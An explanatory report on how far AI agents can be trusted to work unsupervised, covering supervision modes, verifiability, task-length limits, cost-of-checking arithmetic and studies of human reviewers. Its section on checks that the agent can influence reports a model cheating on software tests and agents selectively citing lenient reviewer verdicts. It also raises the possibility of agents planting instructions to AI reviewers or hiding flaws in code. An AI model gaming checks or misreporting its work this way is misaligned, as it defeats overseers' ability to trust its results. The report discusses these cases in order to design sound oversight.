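# How much an AI agent may do unsupervised: verifiability, reliable task length and levels of autonomy

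## What must be decided before an agent works unsupervised

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, together with the software that runs it. The model reads the goal, chooses an action (running a command, querying a database, sending a message), reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the work finished or something stops it. Definitions vary slightly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, also require some ability to perceive, reason and plan. The software around the model holds the permissions and can halt the loop until a person answers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review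 of such software, therefore treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can change for each task and tool.

An organisation that uses an AI agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person looks at its work. An *unsupervised run* is a stretch of work during which no person approves, watches or reviews what the agent does. Most stretches of agent work are still short. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, though roughly one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. How long a run should be depends on how well someone can check the result, how long a task the agent can complete reliably, and how much authority the organisation is willing to give it.

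### Ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, review the finished result, or audit the work later. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar range and bases the choice on the risk of each action, so the same agent might need approval for a payment but only an occasional audit for database lookups.

When users must approve each action, approval becomes a habit, so the arrangement is less strict than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, and the company commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one prompt with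 a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for an engineer guarding a live database. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall over a session, because they were the same at the start. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Users look harder at larger questions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A few approvals at the points where the work could go badly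 wrong may therefore be more useful than hundreds of small ones. The agent must also ask before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a person asked afterwards is getting a notification and has no control.

Someone who monitors an agent lets it act and steps in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's usage data suggest that users move toward this approach as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them, while interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to around 9%. The company interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they rarely monitored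 agents in real time and mostly noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run that took abnormally long. The two findings are compatible, because users can notice that an agent has hung without watching it closely, and slow, hanging or excessive work accounted for 17% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample. The interviewees also tended to hand over small tasks, which finished before watching became worthwhile. The number of interruptions is therefore weak evidence that anyone would be watching in the third hour of a long run.

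These developers discussed review of the finished result more than any other form of supervision. The reviewer sees the whole product but has not seen how it was made. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood agent-written code only superficially and had to reread all of it after every fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Some took shortcuts, assuming that code was correct if it passed the tests or that the agent had done what its plan described. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded and the output is fluent. One therefore needs to know what share of the errors the reviewer catches, as well as that a review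 takes place.

An audit comes later still and covers a sample of past jobs or the overall pattern. By then the actions have taken effect, so an audit mostly protects future runs. It suits agents that do thousands of small, similar jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review alongside approval and monitoring, and advises developers to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

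Much of the control over an agent is exercised before it starts. The developers in the interviews listed forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. An operator can also set escalation triggers, so that the agent runs alone until it encounters, for example, sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

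### Three separate limits

*Verifiability* is how cheaply, quickly and accurately someone can tell whether a result is right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats it as a property of the task. Mathematical proofs are easy to verify, while open-ended research is hard. The framework recommends splitting a task further whenever its output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. A *check* is any test or review of a result, and it can be described by its cost and the share of wrong results it catches. A check that costs almost nothing but misses half the errors can be worse than an expensive one that misses few, depending on how much damage the errors do.

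How long a task an agent can complete reliably depends on both the agent and the kind of work. Task length is usually measured in *human time*, the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this unit. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time of tasks that it completes half the time. The 80% and 99% horizons are defined the same way for those higher success rates, and are shorter. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR estimates human time by averaging the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objects that this leaves out the people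 who failed. Human time also differs from the agent's running time, since an agent may need ten minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

The remaining limit is the *autonomy level*, which is chosen by whoever deploys the agent. An autonomy level is a step on a scale that describes how the work and the decisions are divided between agent and person. Several such scales exist, with different names for their steps. The deployer may choose a low level even for an agent that scores well on everything else.

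None of these limits follows from the others. An agent might write market forecasts as good as an experienced analyst's, but nobody could tell for months. A company that wants a large program rewritten in another language may have a test suite that exposes a faulty version within minutes. That makes it safe to let the agent try repeatedly, but most attempts will fail if the job is far longer than the agent can reliably complete. And an agent may do short, easily checked work very well and still lack permission to do it alone, for instance because a contract requires a named person to sign.

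Measurements of reliable task length, though, also depend on how easily the tasks can be verified. Lee notes that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in real workplaces people may disagree even afterwards about whether someone did a task well. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. In one task the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 12-hour horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do a 12-hour job whose quality is a matter of judgement.

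### Ability and permission

*Allowed autonomy* is what an organisation permits an agent to do without a person, as distinct from what the agent is able to do. For example, an accountant who is able to transfer a million dollars still needs a second signature. Zheng and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They first assess the agent's ability, which sets a ceiling, and then choose a permitted level at or below it according to risk, accountability and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

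They describe two systems in use at their company. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data and starts jobs to repair them. Staff can compare its output with the true data, and the authors call its repairs reversible, but a person still approves the consequential ones because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year, and it may only advise. Nobody can verify its output against an independent source, or undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is installed down a well. The authors judged both systems capable of working one level of autonomy above what they are allowed. The cases illustrate the distinction but don't show that the chosen levels were right, because the company is describing its own decisions and the authors leave an evaluation across further applications to future work.

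The repair jobs also show why *reversibility* needs more than a yes or no answer. It covers whether someone can undo an action, with how much effort and within what time. A repair can be undone on the day it is made, but if it introduces an error nobody notices, every later calculation that uses the data makes it harder to undo. Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The share could be much higher for an agent that sends payments all day.

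The same study argues that agents are now given less autonomy than they can handle. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 completes tasks that take a human nearly five hours about half the time, while 99.9% of stretches of work in Claude Code ended within about 42 minutes. But the 42 minutes are the agent's running time, as the study acknowledges, and an agent could finish a five-hour human task in much less than that. There may be a gap between what agents can do and what they are allowed to do, but this comparison can't show how large it is.

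### Terms for reliability

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a four-hour task is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its chance of completing a 16-hour task is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. This assumes a constant hazard rate, which real agents may not have.

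*pass^k* is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Programmers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is a much easier standard to meet. Pass@k suits a person who can look at eight drafts and keep the good one. Pass^k suits a company that lets an agent answer the same customer request every day, because every attempt needs to work.

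*Required reliability* is the lowest success rate at which giving a job to the agent costs less than giving it to a person. It depends on the job's costs, so it can differ widely between two jobs that the same agent does equally well.

### Three invented jobs

The jobs and round figures in the table are invented to illustrate the decision. In the first job, an agent updates a well-tested program to use a new version of a library (code by other people that the program depends on). In the second, it decides whether to give a customer a requested refund and, if so, pays it. In the third, it researches and writes a market report that managers will base an investment on.

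| Job | Human time and cost | Agent cost | Cost of a check; share of errors caught | Loss from an uncaught error | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade | 4 hours; $400 | $20 | $50; 90% | $2,000 | Reversible |
| Customer refund | 5 minutes; $2.50 | $0.10 | $1; 80% | $50 | Money hard to recover |
| Market report | 16 hours; $1,600 | $40 | $800; 50% | $20,000 | Errors surface months later |

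An error that the check catches costs the human price again, because a person then has to do the job.

The agent's own price hardly matters compared with the cost of checks and errors, because it is only 2.5% to 5% of the human price in all three jobs. A check costs 12.5% of the human price for the upgrade, 40% for the refund and 50% for the report. An uncaught error costs 5 times the human price for the upgrade, 12.5 times for the report and 20 times for the refund. The refund therefore has the heaviest penalty for a mistake relative to the human price, even though it takes a person five minutes and looks like the obvious job to hand over.

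The report's dollar figures don't account for how long its errors can go unnoticed. With the upgrade, the company learns within days how often the agent fails and can adjust its supervision accordingly. But it could commission such reports for months before discovering the first bad forecast, so a clean record over that time would be almost no evidence that the agent should have more freedom.

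## Judging how well the result of a job can be checked

A deployer can judge how verifiable a job is by asking five questions. Do competent people agree on what counts as a correct result? How much effort does checking take compared with doing the work? How soon can the result be checked? How often does the check pass bad work or reject good work? Can the agent influence the check? One bad answer can outweigh several good ones. For example, a forecast of annual sales takes almost no effort to check against actual sales, but only once the year is over.

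### Checking compared with doing

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a result can take much less or much more effort than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

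Preparing a check before a job starts can make the result easier to verify. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths problem and a broad set of test cases for a program. This moves effort to the beginning of the job, so it helps most when many results go through the same check. A company that upgrades libraries every month will use its test suite each time, while one that commissions a single market report has little to reuse.

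Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's delegation framework lists eleven properties of a task: verifiability, complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, reversibility, contextuality (how much background, often sensitive, the task needs) and subjectivity. Verifiability determines how much the delegator must trust the agent. If a machine can confirm the result, the delegator can use an agent it has no reason to trust. For open-ended research, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues base that trust largely on the agent's record on past tasks, which is weak evidence for jobs like the market report.

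Judging reversibility separately from verifiability is useful because even a quick check can come too late. If an agent emails the wrong customer, anyone can see the mistake within seconds, but the email has already been sent.

### Checkable in training and checkable in use

Wei's *verifier's law* is that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. That requires an automatic way of scoring attempts. Wei lists five criteria:

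- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, beyond right or wrong.

As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark failing the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, which weakens the evidence. "Proportional" is also imprecise because verifiability has no unit, so the law is better read as a tendency.

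Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He considers a task verifiable if a model can practise it, meaning that someone can reset the task, run many attempts and reward each one automatically. He contrasts this with older software, which automated whatever programmers could specify.

Both accounts are about training, while a deployer wants to know whether a particular result is right. *Rethinking verifiability* (Kim) distinguishes a problem that comes with its own test from a set of problems that can be scored only by someone who has the answers. Competition maths is in the second group. The developer training the model has an answer key, but a user with a new problem doesn't. Other results are easy for the deployer to check but hard to train on. A company whose agent negotiates with suppliers can read the agreed price in the contract, but a developer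 can't reset a real supplier and repeat the negotiation ten thousand times.

An agent is more likely to be good at a kind of task if it is easy to score in training, but the user may still be unable to tell when the agent is wrong. A model might answer 95% of new maths problems correctly, and the user might have no way to find the 5% it got wrong. The score used in training may also measure something narrower than what the user wants, which is a particular problem with software.

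### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the program as it was before the fix, then proposes a change to the code. Tests that the model has no access to check the change. Some of them fail until the fault is fixed, and others, called regression tests, check that the rest of the program still works.

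METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, and nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They said they would accept only 68% of the human-written ones. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

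Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the fault. How often the tests passed bad work therefore depends on what counts as bad. A company that needs a script to run once may not care about style, and by its standard the tests are wrong less than half the time. The maintainers' standard is better for a program that people will have to modify for ten years.

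The 68% baseline suggests that human review is inconsistent too, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. They rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of these disagreements were probably over minor fixes. METR also lists reasons not to read too much into the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the change after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results could be quite different for newer agents.

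An earlier and much smaller comparison gives an idea of how bad the rejected work is. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none usable as is. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those still got the main function wrong. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a change, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, whereas the original authors had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the agent is now old, but they suggest that a rejected result is often worth repairing. In the three invented jobs, every caught error costs as much as having a person do the whole job, which may be too pessimistic for code.

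### Tests that reject good work

A check can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

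The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the test loads a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

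The 59.4% applies only to problems that had already given a strong model trouble. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit left out 362 others. When maintainers reviewed 31 changes for METR that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. The two results don't contradict each other, because METR's sample is small and OpenAI audited problems where failures were concentrated. If an agent repeatedly fails the same test, someone should check the test as well as the agent.

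OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. The engineers found 249 broken tasks (34% of the 731), and the AI-assisted review found 200 (27%).

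This time the audit also found tests lax enough to pass an incomplete solution. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Lax tests may be harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a wrongly accepted solution leaves no failure to investigate. OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model had failed, so it was poorly suited to finding lax tests. An organisation that investigates only its agent's failures would likewise miss faulty work that its checks accept.

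These findings apply only partly to the library upgrade. The benchmarks' tests were written for one specific change, so passing them sometimes requires matching that change's details. A company's existing tests check behaviour that the upgrade must preserve, so they should produce fewer false rejections. They can still have gaps; in METR's comparison, some changes passed the regression tests but broke other code.

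### Work that only an expert can judge

No one can write a test suite for a good research paper, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had the results graded by people who already knew the questions well. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

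The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with little human help beyond logistics. Yet both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from sensible hypotheses but dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Every number in the papers was reproducible, so a check of the code and numbers would have found little wrong.

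The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The time needed to check the papers is also a finding. Careful grading took experts days, which limited the study to two papers. Quicker review is less reliable, even for human work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

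AI reviewers are cheaper still. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the experts found, but listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. To learn whether a check can tell good work from bad, one has to test it on both. Another reason for caution is that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 update, as Newsroom America reported.

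### Checks that the agent can influence

The research agents also had access to three outside reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Neither agent cheated, but a manager who read only the report would have had too favourable an impression. An agent can influence how its work is checked by choosing which checks to run or which verdicts to pass on.

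Agents also interfere with checks more directly. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could put instructions to an AI reviewer in its output, or hide a weakness in a program that otherwise works perfectly. A deployer can run the tests where the agent can't edit them, keep some of them hidden and give the reviewer the original records instead of the agent's summary. These precautions don't help with a fault that the tests don't cover.

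Letting an agent retry until it passes has a similar effect, even if the agent is honest. Suppose half of its attempts are right, and the tests pass every right attempt and catch 90% of the wrong ones. If a person takes over after one failed attempt, 5% of jobs end with an uncaught error. If the agent instead keeps trying until the tests pass, this rises to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, assuming that attempts are independent. If only one attempt in five is right, retrying gives 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. The error rate rises with retries because each one gives another wrong version a chance to pass. Repeated attempts are therefore safe only if the tests miss very little or the agent is usually right.

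Formally checked proofs avoid nearly all of these problems. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The check is usually quick, its result is unambiguous, and fluent writing does not help an invalid step pass. It rejects proofs with small gaps that a mathematician would readily fill, but the agent can keep working on those. Retries do little harm because the check very rarely passes an invalid proof.

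The proof assistant can't check whether the statement being proved is the one the user cared about. Suppose a user asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is in order. The statement also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. A person therefore still has to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. If the agent writes the statement as well as the proof, it regains some influence over the check.

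### Rating the three jobs

The percentages in this table follow from the invented figures given earlier. The other entries are judgements about how such jobs usually go.

| Question | Library upgrade | Customer refund | Market report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer? | Yes for behaviour, less so for style | Mostly, if the refund policy is clear | For facts and sums, but not for the forecast |
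| Cost of a check, as a share of the human price | 12.5% | 40% | 50% |
| Time until the answer | Minutes for tests, days for faults in use | About two minutes for a review | A working day for a review, months for the outcome |
| Wrong results passed | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Good results rejected | Few, mostly from tests tied to old details | Some, where the policy leaves discretion | Possibly many, since reviewers hold different views |
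| Agent's influence on the check | Large if it can edit the tests, otherwise small | Moderate if the reviewer reads only its summary | Large, since it selects the sources |

The upgrade is the easiest to check, as long as the agent can't change the tests. The report does worst on nearly every question, and spending more on review would not fix that. A second reviewer might catch more factual errors but couldn't know in March what the market will do in November.

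The refund is harder to check than it looks, because some mistakes go unreported. A customer will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid request, but has no reason to report receiving money that the company didn't owe. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss overly generous refunds unless it also reviews a sample of the approved ones.

### Splitting a job into checkable parts

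Tomašev and colleagues' splitting rule, *contract-first decomposition*, divides a job until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The refund divides well because a program can confirm that the order exists, that the request came within the permitted period and that the amount matches the payment. The reviewer then handles only the cases in which the policy requires judgement, such as when a customer says that the parcel arrived damaged.

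Much of the market report can be divided too. Someone can compare each figure with its source, a spreadsheet can recalculate the totals, and the agent can supply the exact passage behind every factual claim. Checking the parts early also catches a wrong sales figure before the agent builds ten pages on it. But splitting the forecast into smaller forecasts doesn't make any of them checkable sooner. Someone also has to specify each piece and its check, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine, low-stakes tasks this overhead can exceed the value of the work.

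Even if every part of a job passes its check, the whole can be wrong, because with enough parts a few errors will get through. If each of 20 parts has a 99% chance of being right after its check, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Other failures occur even when every part is right. One part of a program may output prices in dollars while another treats them as cents, and each passes its own tests. A market report may contain only true statements but omit the competitor that is about to halve its prices. A conclusion may also not follow from the evidence, as in the two research papers, where the experiments ran correctly and the numbers were reproducible. A program therefore needs some tests that run it from end to end. The report needs a reader who knows the market well enough to notice what is missing, and checking the figures beforehand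 leaves that reader more time to look for omissions.

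## Deciding how much to check

A check is worth doing if the errors it catches would have cost more than the check does. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, so a review that is worthwhile for a weak agent can be a waste of money for a strong one.

### The cost of delegating a job

An organisation that delegates a job always pays for the agent and for the check. When the agent gets the job wrong, there is a further cost. If the check catches the error, a person redoes the work, and if the check misses it, the organisation bears the loss. Writing p for the agent's success rate, the average cost is:

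cost of delegating = agent cost + check cost + (1 − p) × (share caught × cost of redoing + share missed × loss)

Delegation breaks even when this equals the cost of giving the job to a person. Solving for p gives the required reliability:

required reliability = 1 − (human cost − agent cost − check cost) ÷ (share caught × cost of redoing + share missed × loss)

Without a check, using the agent for the library upgrade saves $380 compared with paying a person, and each error costs $2,000. The agent can fail in 380/2,000, or 19%, of upgrades before it costs more than a person, so the required reliability is 81%. The check cuts the saving to $330 but also cuts the average cost of an error to 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $560. The agent can then fail in 330/560, or 59%, of upgrades before it costs more than a person, so the required reliability falls to 41%.

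For the refund, the required reliability is 95.2% without a check and 88.3% with one. For the market report, it is 92.2% without a review and 93.0% with one, so paying for the review makes delegation harder to justify. The review costs half as much as the whole report, and because it misses half of the errors, the average error still costs $10,800. But the result is close, and a review that cost $700 instead of $800, or caught 60% of errors instead of 50%, would lower the required reliability slightly.

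Whether to check is a separate decision from whether to delegate. A check saves money if it costs less than the agent's error rate × the share of errors the check catches × the difference between the loss from an error and the cost of redoing the task. Checking the upgrade therefore saves money if the agent fails more than 3.5% of the time, and checking the refund does if it fails more than 2.6% of the time. If the agent gets 90% of upgrades right, an upgrade costs $126 with the check and $220 without, but at 98% it costs $81 with the check and $60 without. Reviewing the report would save money only if the agent failed more than 8.7% of the time, and a person would then be cheaper than the agent anyway. With these figures, having the agent write the report and someone review it is not the cheapest choice at any success rate.

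### When the person makes mistakes too

The formula uses average losses. An average of $20,000 per bad report might mean that most bad reports cost about that much, or that one in a hundred costs $2 million, which a small company might not survive. The formula also assumes that the agent and the reviewer make errors independently, but an ambiguous refund policy could easily mislead both. It also assumes that the check never rejects good work. If the upgrade's check rejected 10% of good results, the required reliability would rise from 41% to 44%.

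The least realistic assumption is that the person never errs. If a person instead makes an uncaught error in 5% of jobs, the real cost of human work rises by 5% of the loss, which is $100 for an upgrade, $2.50 for a refund and $1,000 for a report. Redoing a job after a caught error also costs that much more.

| Job | Person never errs, no check | Person never errs, check | Person errs in 5% of jobs, no check | Person errs in 5% of jobs, check |
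|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade | 81% | 41% | 76% | 34% |
| Customer refund | 95.2% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 72.1% |
| Market report | 92.2% | 93.0% | 87.2% | 84.4% |

If the person who would otherwise do the work also makes mistakes, all the reliability requirements for the agent fall, and checking now helps for the report. Mistakes make the person a more expensive alternative, so it makes sense to use weaker agents, which make more errors for the review to catch. If the person gets only about one report in a hundred wrong, the agent needs to be equally reliable with or without the check. Above that error rate, the check lowers the required reliability. This assumes that nobody reviews the person's report. Even so, an organisation that has never measured its own error rate can't be confident that the review isn't worth paying for.

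### How hard the reviewer looks

So far the check has been something the organisation buys in a fixed size, but the person doing it decides how much effort to put in. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that decision. A worker chooses d, the probability of handing a job to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. If the worker alone succeeds at rate w, the AI succeeds at rate a, and f(s) is the chance of detecting an error with effort s, then:

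success rate = (1 − d) × w + d × [a + (1 − a) × f(s) × w]

The last term covers errors that the worker detects and then corrects by redoing the job. Leaving out the AI's own price, which the authors often set to zero, the worker's cost is:

cost = (1 − d) × C + d × [v(s) + (1 − a) × f(s) × C]

Here C is the cost of doing the job by hand and v(s) is the cost of checking. More checking effort detects more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker picks the d and s that give the best balance of success, failure and cost.

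Both expressions are linear in d, so if delegating one job in ten makes the worker slightly better off, delegating all ten makes the worker better off still. The best choice is therefore to delegate everything or nothing. If a tiny change in ability makes delegating slightly better instead of slightly worse, the worker switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

The paper's illustrative values show how large these jumps can be. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a right result is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one. By delegating without checking, the worker loses 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 units, on average. Someone who is poor at checking does every job by hand as long as the burden of doing so is below 1.4 units, and hands every job to the AI unchecked once it is higher. At that point the success rate drops from 75% to 65%, although the worker's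 ability has hardly changed.

A faster worker, for whom a job by hand takes 1 unit, never delegates without checking. Getting better at finding errors changes nothing until the best level of checking would catch about 35% of the AI's errors. The worker then starts delegating everything and checking it with about three quarters of the maximum effort. The success rate at that point is about 74%, so a slightly better checker produces slightly worse work. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother, because in this example checking effort grows gradually from zero.

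A better AI can also make the results worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, poor checkers whose manual cost is between 0.7 and 1.4 units switch from working by hand to delegating without checking, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. None of these workers is careless or mistaken about the AI, but their employer suffers because it loses more from a failure than they do. Huang and colleagues show that rewarding observable checking reduces the problem. They also find that workers switch gradually instead of all at once if each additional bit of delegation is more burdensome to them than the last.

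The model has little data behind it so far. The paper fits it to one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 cases entirely right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15 in about a third less time. These results give an estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors, but it rests on a single additional correct case. The paper presents this as an illustration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

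*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to find an error. A sensible reviewer stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out if it gets through. The reviewer should then stop when 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error, whether the agent started with errors in 5% of them or 30%. A better agent therefore shortens the review without reducing the errors that get through, until it is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors quicker to find reduces the number that get through. A reviewer who believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per job, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the missed errors. These exact results depend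 on how the chance of finding an error is assumed to change during the search, but under any such assumption, too much trust makes work faster and worse, or at best no different.

### What reviewers catch

The invented jobs have checks that catch 90%, 80% and 50% of errors. Reviewers in experiments often catch fewer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault but passed the supplied tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 faults they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed a fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had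 and 5.8 minutes when they hadn't.

Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an organisation should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work. The share of faults fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so any single figure for the share caught is unreliable. If the upgrade's check caught 39% of errors instead of 90%, the required reliability would be 76%, almost as high as with no check.

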